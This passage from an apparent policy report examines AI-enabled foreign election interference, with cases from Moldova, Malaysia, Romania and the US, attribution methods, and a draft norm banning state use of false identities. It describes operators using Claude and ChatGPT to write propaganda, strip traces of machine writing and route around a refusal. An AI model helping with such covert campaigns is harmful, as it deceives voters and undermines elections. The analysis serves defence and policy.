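| Articles for Moldovan readers | A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet | About 2,000 views for the one post it matched exactly |

The Moldovan case is the clearest example of AI-enabled interference in a national election. The former editor used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, which ran on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets repeated them, which made a single claim seem to have several independent sources. The editor also spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, in which her party kept its majority. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' work involved Claude, so the 2,000 views are a poor measure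 of the whole campaign.

The Malaysian platform was more ambitious. It combined census data with millions of voter records to find racial and religious divisions in all 222 constituencies, and it ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. Its operators could also set how many artificial views a post received, which is a reason to distrust any operator's reach figures. Anthropic found no sign that the content had spread to real communities. It also did not link the platform or the French agency's sites to a foreign government, so neither is a clear case of state interference.

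China's effort appears to be much larger, though much of it aims to silence critics. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described a programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to write comments for accounts posing as people in different parts of the world.

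AI makes posts easier to write, but it does not seem to make them much easier to spread. OpenAI found that some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were already popular. Anthropic similarly found that material reached the largest real audiences when state media carried it. Both companies can describe only the operations they caught, and a University at Buffalo blog post points out that the most effective campaigns may go undetected.

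### Networks of artificial personas

A newer worry is that AI agents could run networks of fake people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a warning published in *Science* in 2026, describes groups of agents that work together and adapt by imitating human social behavior. Unlike older bots, which repeat a prewritten message, these agents could join a local discussion, remember earlier conversations and change their approach when people ignored them.

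People judge which opinions are normal partly by what others around them seem to think. If forty neighbours in an online group appear to have lost faith in the voting system, a reader may conclude that most people have, even if none of the forty would have persuaded her in an argument. The persuasion experiments did not measure this danger, because a survey in which each person talks one-to-one with a chatbot cannot test it.

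There is little evidence so far that such swarms are being used in elections. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of risks in Africa that draws on Mali and Ethiopia, calls them a plausible near-future development and asks researchers to agree on signs for recognising them. The Malaysian platform had some of the components of a swarm, including software that made new accounts behave like ordinary users for a while before it deployed them. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, found that generative AI had not caused the widespread catastrophic effects some people feared in the 2024 elections, but warned against taking this as a sign of stability. Their warning seems fair, since the models of 2024 were much worse than current models at working without supervision.

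### Romania's annulled election

Romania comes closest to a case in which interference changed a result, but the public evidence is weaker than many accounts suggest. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, led the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with nearly 23 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the round on 6 December, two days before the scheduled runoff. Nearly 48,000 Romanians had already voted in it, according to *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next*.

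The court acted after the president declassified intelligence files on the campaign. According to one file, 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu had become highly active two weeks before the vote, and nearly 800 of them had been created in 2016. The files also included an allegation, reported by Fox News, that one TikTok user had paid others more than $381,000 to promote Georgescu. If the files are accurate, they are good evidence of a coordinated and partly hidden campaign.

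They are weaker evidence that Russia ran it. Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) reports that the country's general prosecutor blamed Russia for a campaign of bots and trolls. But the Romanian news site Snoop had reported in December 2024 that the National Liberals, a mainstream party, paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeated election, has said that Georgescu "without a doubt" benefited from Russian infrastructure. Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election* (2026) says that Dan first suggested a report on the affair would probably appear by the end of January 2026, and that his officials later moved the date to the end of April, but no report appeared then either.

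The part AI played is even less clear. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis* notes that the court cited non-transparent use of digital technology and AI among its reasons. But buying old accounts and paying influencers does not require AI, and nobody has publicly established how many votes the campaign won. The judges annulled the election on the basis of allegations that the public still cannot fully check.

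### The American elections of 2024 and 2026

Matishak (2026) reports in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* that American intelligence agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election. His sources described a classified assessment, which concluded that Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns, and that Russia's was the most significant and aimed to help Trump. The lack of evidence does not rule out an effect on voters, because investigators can examine a voting system for signs of tampering but have no comparable way to find out why a million people voted as they did.

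The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in the United States since AI models became able to do long tasks unsupervised. Three weeks before the vote, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that all three countries were using AI for disinformation and that Russia had been the most aggressive. It was not clear whether they had used their newer methods of planning whole campaigns with chatbots in these elections. Two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees described Russian disinformation and more targeted Chinese efforts, according to *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *U.S. Intelligence Warns of Russian Disinformation Campaign Targeting 2026 Midterm Elections* (Torres, 2026), published on a small news site, linked a Russian operation to AI videos that imitated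 Hollywood celebrities but gave no firm figure for how many voters saw them.

No public assessment of interference in the midterms seems to have appeared by early December, and one may be harder to produce than in earlier years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has scaled back work against foreign disinformation. DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) describes weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies. A state election official who found a suspicious network in October therefore had fewer people to ask about it.

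Accusations of interference can also damage an election. In a televised speech in July, Trump alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 election, but he offered no evidence that anyone had disrupted the voting. CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers rehearsed before the midterms how to respond if he used a claim of foreign interference to reject the results. A norm against interference would give such claims more weight, so the norm would depend heavily on outsiders being able to check them.

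### How investigators link an operation to a state

Attribution usually proceeds in steps, from a group of accounts to the people who run them, then to their employer, and finally to a government. The fake news sites in Anthropic's report used the same hosting setup, had addresses registered from France within the same ten weeks, and published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. These clues connected the sites to one account and then to the advertising agency. Anthropic suspected that the agency's client had an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but could not identify the client and found no evidence that a government was in charge.

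Language and working hours can suggest which country an operation comes from. In a case of deceptive emails to American officials, OpenAI noticed that the users claimed to work for a Hong Kong company but wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours. These clues are not conclusive, because Singapore is in the same time zone and also uses simplified characters, and someone who wanted to frame China could imitate both habits. Shared material is also weak evidence by itself that two operations are connected. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes two Chinese operations that used some of the same images, but OpenAI considered this insufficient to prove a connection.

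AI removes some of the clues that investigators used to rely on. Foreign operators once gave themselves away with clumsy grammar, or by posting the same sentence from hundreds of accounts. A model can write fluent Romanian for someone who speaks none and phrase the same complaint in a hundred different ways. Anthropic found operators asking Claude to remove the usual marks of machine-written text and to strip the names of Russian and Chinese state outlets from articles before republishing them. The size of an operation is also a poorer clue, because a small firm can now do work that once suggested a government with a large staff.

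However, AI companies can see how an operation is made. A social media platform usually sees only the finished post, but a model provider may hold the operator's instructions, rejected drafts and reports to a supervisor. The Iranian users hid their locations with foreign telephone numbers and virtual private networks, but told Claude which institutions they worked for. The Chinese user revealed a whole programme by asking ChatGPT to edit status reports. Such evidence is harder to fake than a posting schedule, because an impostor would have to keep up the pretence even in messages they expected nobody to read.

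This advantage may not last. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly use several companies' models, so each company may see only part of the work. The Chinese programme also ran models on its own computers, where no outside company holds records. Model providers will probably keep catching careless operators but miss many careful ones. They also can't follow content once it leaves their service, so they need platforms, journalists and governments to trace it. For example, Anthropic began its inquiry into the Central African operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian mercenaries.

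Rival governments also have reason to doubt what these companies report. Most of the records belong to American firms, which have their own interests and cannot simply publish users' private messages. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that took part in American arguments about AI. OpenAI has a commercial stake in those arguments, so Beijing could easily dismiss the findings, though they may well be right. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let outside investigators examine its records on site. Independent researchers could check the evidence for an influence operation in the same way, although Beijing would probably want some of them to be from outside the United States.

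## What a norm against AI-enabled interference in democratic processes would need

A government that uses a network of fake accounts to interfere in a foreign election may not be breaking any clear rule. International law forbids a state to falsify another country's vote count, but many lawyers doubt that it forbids deceiving that country's voters. Voluntary texts since 2015 have added some protection for voting systems and some promises from technology companies, but they largely leave this gap in place.

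### What the existing rules cover

The ban on intervention is customary law, which binds every state without a treaty. Its usual definition comes from the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), which ruled against the United States for, among other things, arming and training rebels in Nicaragua. A state breaks the rule if it coerces another state on matters that state may decide freely, such as its political system. Elections are plainly among those matters, so the dispute is over what counts as coercion.

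CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, part of an online legal guide from NATO's cyber defence centre, describes two readings of "coercion". Under the narrower reading, an act is coercive only if a state designs it to make another state do something or refrain from doing it. Under the wider one, depriving the other state of control over the matter is enough. For example, if a foreign agency sends thousands of voters the wrong polling date, it doesn't force their government to do anything, but it may well take away some of the government's control over its own election. Neither reading covers ordinary persuasion or propaganda. CCDCOE's *Scenario 01* applies the test to an imaginary election and concludes that tampering with the count would probably amount to intervention, but that false stories from fake accounts, leaked emails and advertisements from a hidden sponsor probably would not.

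The reasoning is that a voter who has read propaganda still makes up her own mind. One can object that she chose less freely if the forty neighbours who influenced her were invented. In the Russian campaign of 2016, paid staff posed as American activists. Lipovský (2024), in *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations*, places that campaign in a grey zone between the clearly lawful and the clearly unlawful. He suggests that states once took little interest in propaganda because it was hard to deliver without entering the other country. The internet has removed that difficulty, but the law has hardly changed.

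Governments agree about the extreme cases. Wheatley's *Cyber Operations Targeting Democracy* quotes American and British legal officials who said in 2016 and 2018 that manipulating another country's election results would break the rule against intervention. Germany goes further in the positions collected by CCDCOE, saying that disinformation could also break the rule if it incited riots that seriously impeded voting, or if it significantly eroded trust in the state. Iran's armed forces took a broader view in July 2020, when they gave "engineering the public opinions on the eve of the elections" as an example of gross intervention. Three months later, according to American officials, Iranian hackers sent threatening emails to American voters in the name of a far-right group.

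Some lawyers think existing law already requires more. In 2020 a large group of them signed ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections Against Foreign Electoral Interference*, which would require states to refrain from cyber operations that undermine public confidence in an election, and to take feasible steps against operations from their own territory. But this is the signatories' view of the law, and governments have not agreed to it. The phrase about public confidence is also very broad. An accurate foreign report on faulty voting machines would also undermine confidence, perhaps justifiably.

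The voluntary texts mostly address other problems. In 2015, experts from twenty governments, including the American, Chinese and Russian ones, agreed on eleven UN norms for conduct in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts online. The 2015 text did not mention elections. The United States classed its own election systems as critical infrastructure in 2017, and a 2021 UN expert report gave electoral processes as an example. This helps to protect voter rolls and counting machines, but it does not cover fake online personas that pose as a voter's neighbours, because they damage neither.

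The 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace asks its supporters to strengthen their capacity to prevent "malign interference by foreign actors" in elections through malicious cyber activities. Supporters promise to improve their own defences, but they do not quite promise to stay out of other countries' elections. The wording also seems to leave out accounts opened under false names, since opening one involves no hacking. Russia and China have not joined.

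At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. They promised to act against realistic audio, video and images that faked what candidates or officials said or did, or that misled people about how to vote. The accord did not cover text, which is what most AI personas produce, and it placed no duties on governments.

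### The dispute over information security

Russia and China have long wanted rules on hostile information. In 2009 they and four Central Asian states signed an agreement that listed information harmful to a country's political system and its moral and cultural life among the threats to that country. They proposed codes of conduct along similar lines at the UN in 2011 and 2015. They argue that a foreign power can bring down a government with information as well as with military force, and they point to the uprisings in Georgia and Ukraine in the early 2000s, which they blame on Western money and media. They also note that American companies own most of the platforms where people around the world argue about politics.

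Liberal governments reply that a ban on destabilising information would help rulers silence critics. For example, a foreign newspaper's report on a president's secret bank accounts might destabilise his government because it is true. The government could cite the ban to block the newspaper, and then to arrest citizens who shared the report.

Liberal states have interfered in other countries' politics themselves, which makes it harder for them to argue for a norm against it. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 81 American and 36 Soviet or Russian interventions in foreign elections between 1946 and 2000, some open and some secret. More recently, researchers at Stanford and the company Graphika exposed an influence operation run by the Pentagon, as *The Rise and Fall of America’s Response to Foreign Election Meddling* (DiResta and Jurecic, 2025) notes. In 2020 Facebook removed fake accounts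 in the Central African Republic that had been arguing with Russian ones, and linked them to people associated with the French military. A Russian diplomat could fairly ask whether the United States and France would sign a rule against such operations.

Americans now also disagree about whether countering foreign influence is a kind of censorship. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, dissolved the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force to free resources and, in her words, to end "risks of further weaponization". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) put its foreign-influence staff on leave. In April the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, closed his department's office against foreign information manipulation. He said its predecessor had "actively silenced and censored the voices of Americans", but Defense One (2025) reported that there was no evidence for this.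 Later that year Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would shrink the intelligence centre on foreign influence and divide its functions among other offices. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *What Just Happened* described the centre as the last federal body devoted to the subject.

DiResta and Jurecic consider the censorship charge baseless, though they accept that officials sometimes misidentified foreign operations and that people can reasonably ask how far, if at all, a government should be involved with social media. The practical loss is clearer. David Becker, an election law expert, told CBS News that states often see only the effects of an attack and not its source. Nearly 40 chief election officials asked the homeland security secretary in a letter to keep the federal security services that states relied on. The administration has done some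 rebuilding. According to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*, Gabbard chose two officials to coordinate intelligence on threats to the 2026 elections. But an administration that regards much of this work as censorship seems unlikely to propose an international norm that depends on it.

### A rule about conduct

The two sides might come closer if a norm ignored what a message says and looked only at how a state delivers it. Four features would have to be present together. The state hides its part in the operation, it directs the people or machines that carry it out, they use false identities, and their target is an election or other democratic process. Nobody would have to decide whether a post was true, which should calm liberal governments. One sentence could say this:

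*No state may use false identities, whether people or AI systems operate them, to influence an election or other democratic process in another country, either directly or through anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control.*

The last words come from the ordinary law of state responsibility, so courts and foreign ministries already have some experience applying them. "Other democratic process" would include referendums and contests within parties. In February 2025, for example, a WeChat account that Canada linked to China ran a campaign against Chrystia Freeland while she was running for leader of the Liberal Party.

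The sentence mentions AI, but a government could breach it without using AI. If a breach required AI, an accused government could claim that its staff had typed every word, and the victim would have to prove otherwise. Much of the activity that Romania's intelligence files described in 2024 also needed no AI. The sentence mentions AI only to stop a government from arguing that a persona with no person behind it does not count as a false identity.

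Negotiators would have to agree on what "interference" means. The Council on Foreign Relations uses the word only for attempts to disrupt voting or counting, and calls attempts to change voters' minds "influence", whether they are open or covert. An American official who used the words this way could agree to a ban on interference without intending it to cover fake accounts used to sway voters.

China would have a different objection. It holds no competitive national elections, so it would give up a tool and get little protection in return. Replacing "an election or other democratic process" with "domestic politics" would address this, but the United States would then have to give up operations like one that Reuters reported in 2024, in which the CIA had used false identities on Chinese social media to spread criticism of Xi's government. The wider wording seems fairer, but Washington would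 probably refuse it.

### Three cases

Suppose an intelligence service pays a contractor to run 400 AI personas that pose as residents of one closely fought district for six weeks before an election. They join local groups, complain about the roads and gradually turn against one candidate. This breaks the draft norm even if every complaint is accurate, because the operation deceives residents about who is speaking. Under existing law, the targeted state would have to argue that the personas coerced it, and would probably lose.

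The draft bans false identities, so it would not apply if the service secretly paid real influencers to post under their own names, as alleged in one claim about Romania. Banning all hidden state support instead could cover them, but it might also prohibit a foreign grant to a human rights group whose members would be in danger if the donor were known. Many countries already forbid foreign money in campaigns, and it seems better to leave paid influencers to those laws.

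A state broadcaster that used AI to translate its election coverage would not breach the norm, however slanted the coverage, because it would be publishing under its own name. This would hold even if AI let it publish more than its human translators could have managed, such as 20 articles a day in 30 languages, or 600 in total. The same applies to the BBC and Deutsche Welle. A country that dislikes the coverage can regulate the broadcaster under its own law, as the European Union did when it suspended RT, a Russian state outlet, in 2022.

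The answer changes when the same articles appear on websites that pretend to be local newspapers. During Canada's 2025 election, Canadian officials observed a network of sites doing roughly this with Russian state media items. The broadcaster would be responsible for the disguise if it had arranged it, and a government that had ordered it would be in breach of the norm. Russia might object that this leaves its outlets open to constant suspicion. That is true, but the outlets can avoid most of the suspicion by putting their names on what they publish.

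The third case is a foreign company's chatbot that gives more favorable answers about one candidate than another. If no government ordered this, it does not breach the norm. The slant may come from the model's training data, or from a published law the company must obey in its home country.

A secret order from the company's government to favour the candidate would be much more serious, given how far a conversation can move opinion. The draft would not cover this either, because the chatbot is openly that company's product. Negotiators could add a clause against secret instructions to AI companies, but violations would be hard to prove. Testers could show that the chatbot was biased by asking it a thousand questions about each candidate, and they would still not know who had wanted the bias. Governments could then file a complaint about every answer they disliked, which would bring back the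 dispute over content. National laws that require AI companies to disclose instructions from governments look like a safer remedy, although a company under real pressure at home might break them.

A state could also slant a chatbot it doesn't run. Drozdiak reports a concern that rival states could groom chatbots so that disinformation appears in the answers people get when they search with AI. A state that did this by filling invented news sites with articles for models to draw on would break the draft norm, even if no voter visited the sites.

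### Proof and complaint

A norm about conduct is only useful if someone can establish who did what. During a campaign, that person should preferably not be a minister standing for re-election. Since 2019, Canada has given this job to a panel of five senior civil servants, who decide by consensus and act during the caretaker period, which begins when Parliament dissolves. Under the Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections (CRTE)*, which has since replaced the original protocol, the panel should also have a sixth member from outside government, though it can work without one. If the panel decides to warn the public itself, it must first give the prime minister and the other party leaders the same briefing.

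The panel sets a high threshold for such a warning, and it gave none in the elections of 2019, 2021 or 2025. It weighs how far an incident threatens a free and fair vote, how it may affect trust in the result, and how confident officials are in the intelligence. It has good reason to be slow to warn, because a warning can itself influence the election or draw attention to an operation that nobody had noticed.

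The Government of Canada's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* describes how this worked in the spring of 2025. The panel met 17 times to prepare and eight more times once the campaign began. When WeChat posts about the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, attracted high engagement, the panel had officials attribute them to China at a press briefing. The officials also published the details in Chinese as well as English and French. At the same briefing, they described the Russian network only in general terms because few people were reading it.

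The case of Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate, was harder. Chinese authorities had offered a reward for his arrest in December 2024, and hostile posts about him continued during the campaign. The panel did not name him publicly at first, partly to protect his privacy and partly because the posts had little reach. Officials named him on 21 April, a week before the vote. They had also contacted Meta about one campaign against him and had spoken twice to Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat. The panel concluded that no incident had threatened the election. The government's task force said the interference attempts were often difficult to attribute to a foreign actor, according to Global News' *Canada's election saw 'small scale' foreign interference attempts*.

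Canada thus decided who ran an operation separately from whether to say so, two decisions that governments easily confuse. An international norm would need a standard for deciding who ran an operation, and it could require two independent kinds of evidence. Suppose investigators examine 100 suspicious networks, 30 of them run by foreign governments. A method that recognises 90 per cent of these, but also wrongly blames a government for 20 per cent of the others, would produce 27 correct accusations and 14 false ones. Requiring a second, independent method of equal accuracy to agree would leave about 24 correct accusations and only 3 false ones, but it would miss about three more of the foreign-run networks. An AI company's records and a bank's payment records might count as independent, but reports in two newspapers based on the same leaked intelligence file would not.

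Friendly governments can also check one another's work. The G7 set up its Rapid Response Mechanism in 2018 to share information about foreign threats to democracy and respond to them together. Canada chairs it, the European Union takes part, and Poland became an associate member in February 2026, joining Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Sweden and NATO. Before Moldova's election in September 2025, several members monitored the same networks in real time, which the mechanism describes as a first. They concluded that pro-Russian actors had spread manipulative material to discredit the election and its results. Global Affairs Canada's *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM) releases report on joint monitoring* (2026) announced the full findings on 17 April, more than six months after the vote, which was too late to help voters but still useful for the record.

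All the members are Western states or their partners, so Moscow can dismiss their findings as it dismisses any one government's. Findings from experts in countries outside the dispute might be harder to dismiss, but those experts would need an AI company's consent to see its records. The accused government would probably still deny everything.

A private complaint before a public accusation could let the other government close an operation without admitting that it had existed. The victim could list the accounts and dates, ask the other government to stop, and allow it perhaps three days to do so in the last weeks of a campaign. In April 2025 Canada formally reminded all foreign missions how diplomats should behave during an election, after hearing that some foreign dignitaries might try to influence it through community groups. The Canadian government thinks the reminder may have reduced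 such activity, though diplomats can also become more discreet. The effect of the American warning to Russia in October 2016 is more disputed.

A channel for discussing interference does not help if a government prefers not to raise the subject. In July, Trump accused China of meddling, but he did not mention it in public when Xi came to Washington in September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

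### What companies would owe, and what a breach would cost

AI companies hold some of the best evidence, so a norm would need their reliable cooperation. When they shut down an influence operation, they could keep the records long enough for others to examine and notify an agreed office in the target country. They could also share the operation's technical traces with other AI companies and social media platforms, since operators now spread their work across several services. The duty they may find hardest to accept is treating their own government's operations the same way, but rival states would not take their reports seriously otherwise.

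These duties concern covert operations and would not require a company to judge its users' politics. They also would not constrain a state that runs an open model on its own computers. Labels that show where an image or video came from can help with forged pictures of a candidate, but they help much less with a two-line comment that anyone can copy and paste. Shoker and colleagues note that commercial laboratories are often willing to publish their research on such labeling tools.

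The norm would also need government staff to receive companies' reports, since a duty to report would mean little without them. DiResta and Jurecic write that lawsuits over alleged censorship led American agencies to stop talking to platforms, even about hostile foreign actors, and that the units doing this work later closed.

The consequences of a breach depend partly on the law. If a covert campaign counted as prohibited intervention, the victim could take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending an obligation to the offender. If the campaign broke only a voluntary norm, the victim would be limited to lawful but unfriendly steps like sanctions, expulsions and public exposure.

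The G7 mechanism used joint exposure three times in 2025. Its January statement concerned covert Russian activity by RT and the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor. The other two concerned Hong Kong's warrants for activists abroad and Iranian plots against exiles. Exposure does not appear to have discouraged Russia much. *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reported that Kremlin-backed groups were renewing tactics from earlier elections. They might have done more without the exposure, but nobody can observe that. Sanctions on contractors might work better than sanctions on the state that hires them. A contractor has employees who want to travel and a bank that can close its account, so sanctions may lead it to raise its price or turn the work down.

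### Which confidence-building tools transfer

Incident notification, which Washington and Beijing have agreed on for AI accidents, is close to useless against state interference. A government has reason to send an alert about a runaway agent because it did not want the accident. A covert campaign is deliberate, so the government behind it would be reporting its own offence. The victim could not infer anything from silence either, because an innocent government would also have no reason to send an alert.

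Warnings between governments would still be useful only when the operators are private, like the French advertising agency and the Turkish technology company in Anthropic's report. If the French or Turkish government learned of such an operation, it could warn the target country without admitting any wrongdoing of its own. The Oxford lawyers think states already have a duty to act in such cases.

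| Tool | Use against election interference |
|---|---|
| Incident notification | Only for private operators on a state's territory |
| Contact points and hotlines | Complaints, and urgent checks on forged statements |
| Regular review meetings | Discussing complaints after an election |
| Advance notice | A public list of a state's outlets and accounts |
| Foreign observers | Already common at polling stations, but they can't see who runs an account |
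| Joint tests | Among allies, since shared detection methods would teach an offender to evade them |
| Inspections | None that a state would accept, as they would mean entering its intelligence agencies |

Of the confidence-building measures, contact points between governments carry over best to election interference. Suppose that on the evening before a vote, a video appears in which the American president endorses a candidate in another country. That country's election commission could ask the US government whether the video was genuine and have an answer before the polls opened. In such cases, the government being asked usually wants to tell the truth, because someone has faked its own leader's voice.

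Review meetings could follow the naval model, but they would be less comfortable. An official who admitted to running 400 personas posing as residents of a foreign town could not plausibly call it a mistake, as a captain could after coming too close to another ship.

The list of outlets and accounts is the closest equivalent to the traditional advance notice of a military exercise. Each government would publish the broadcasters, websites and social media accounts it uses to address foreign audiences, and update the list before an election abroad. A government would leave its covert accounts off. But if investigators later tied one of them to the state, its absence from the list would show that the state had hidden it, so they would not need to argue about the content of its posts or the motives behind them.
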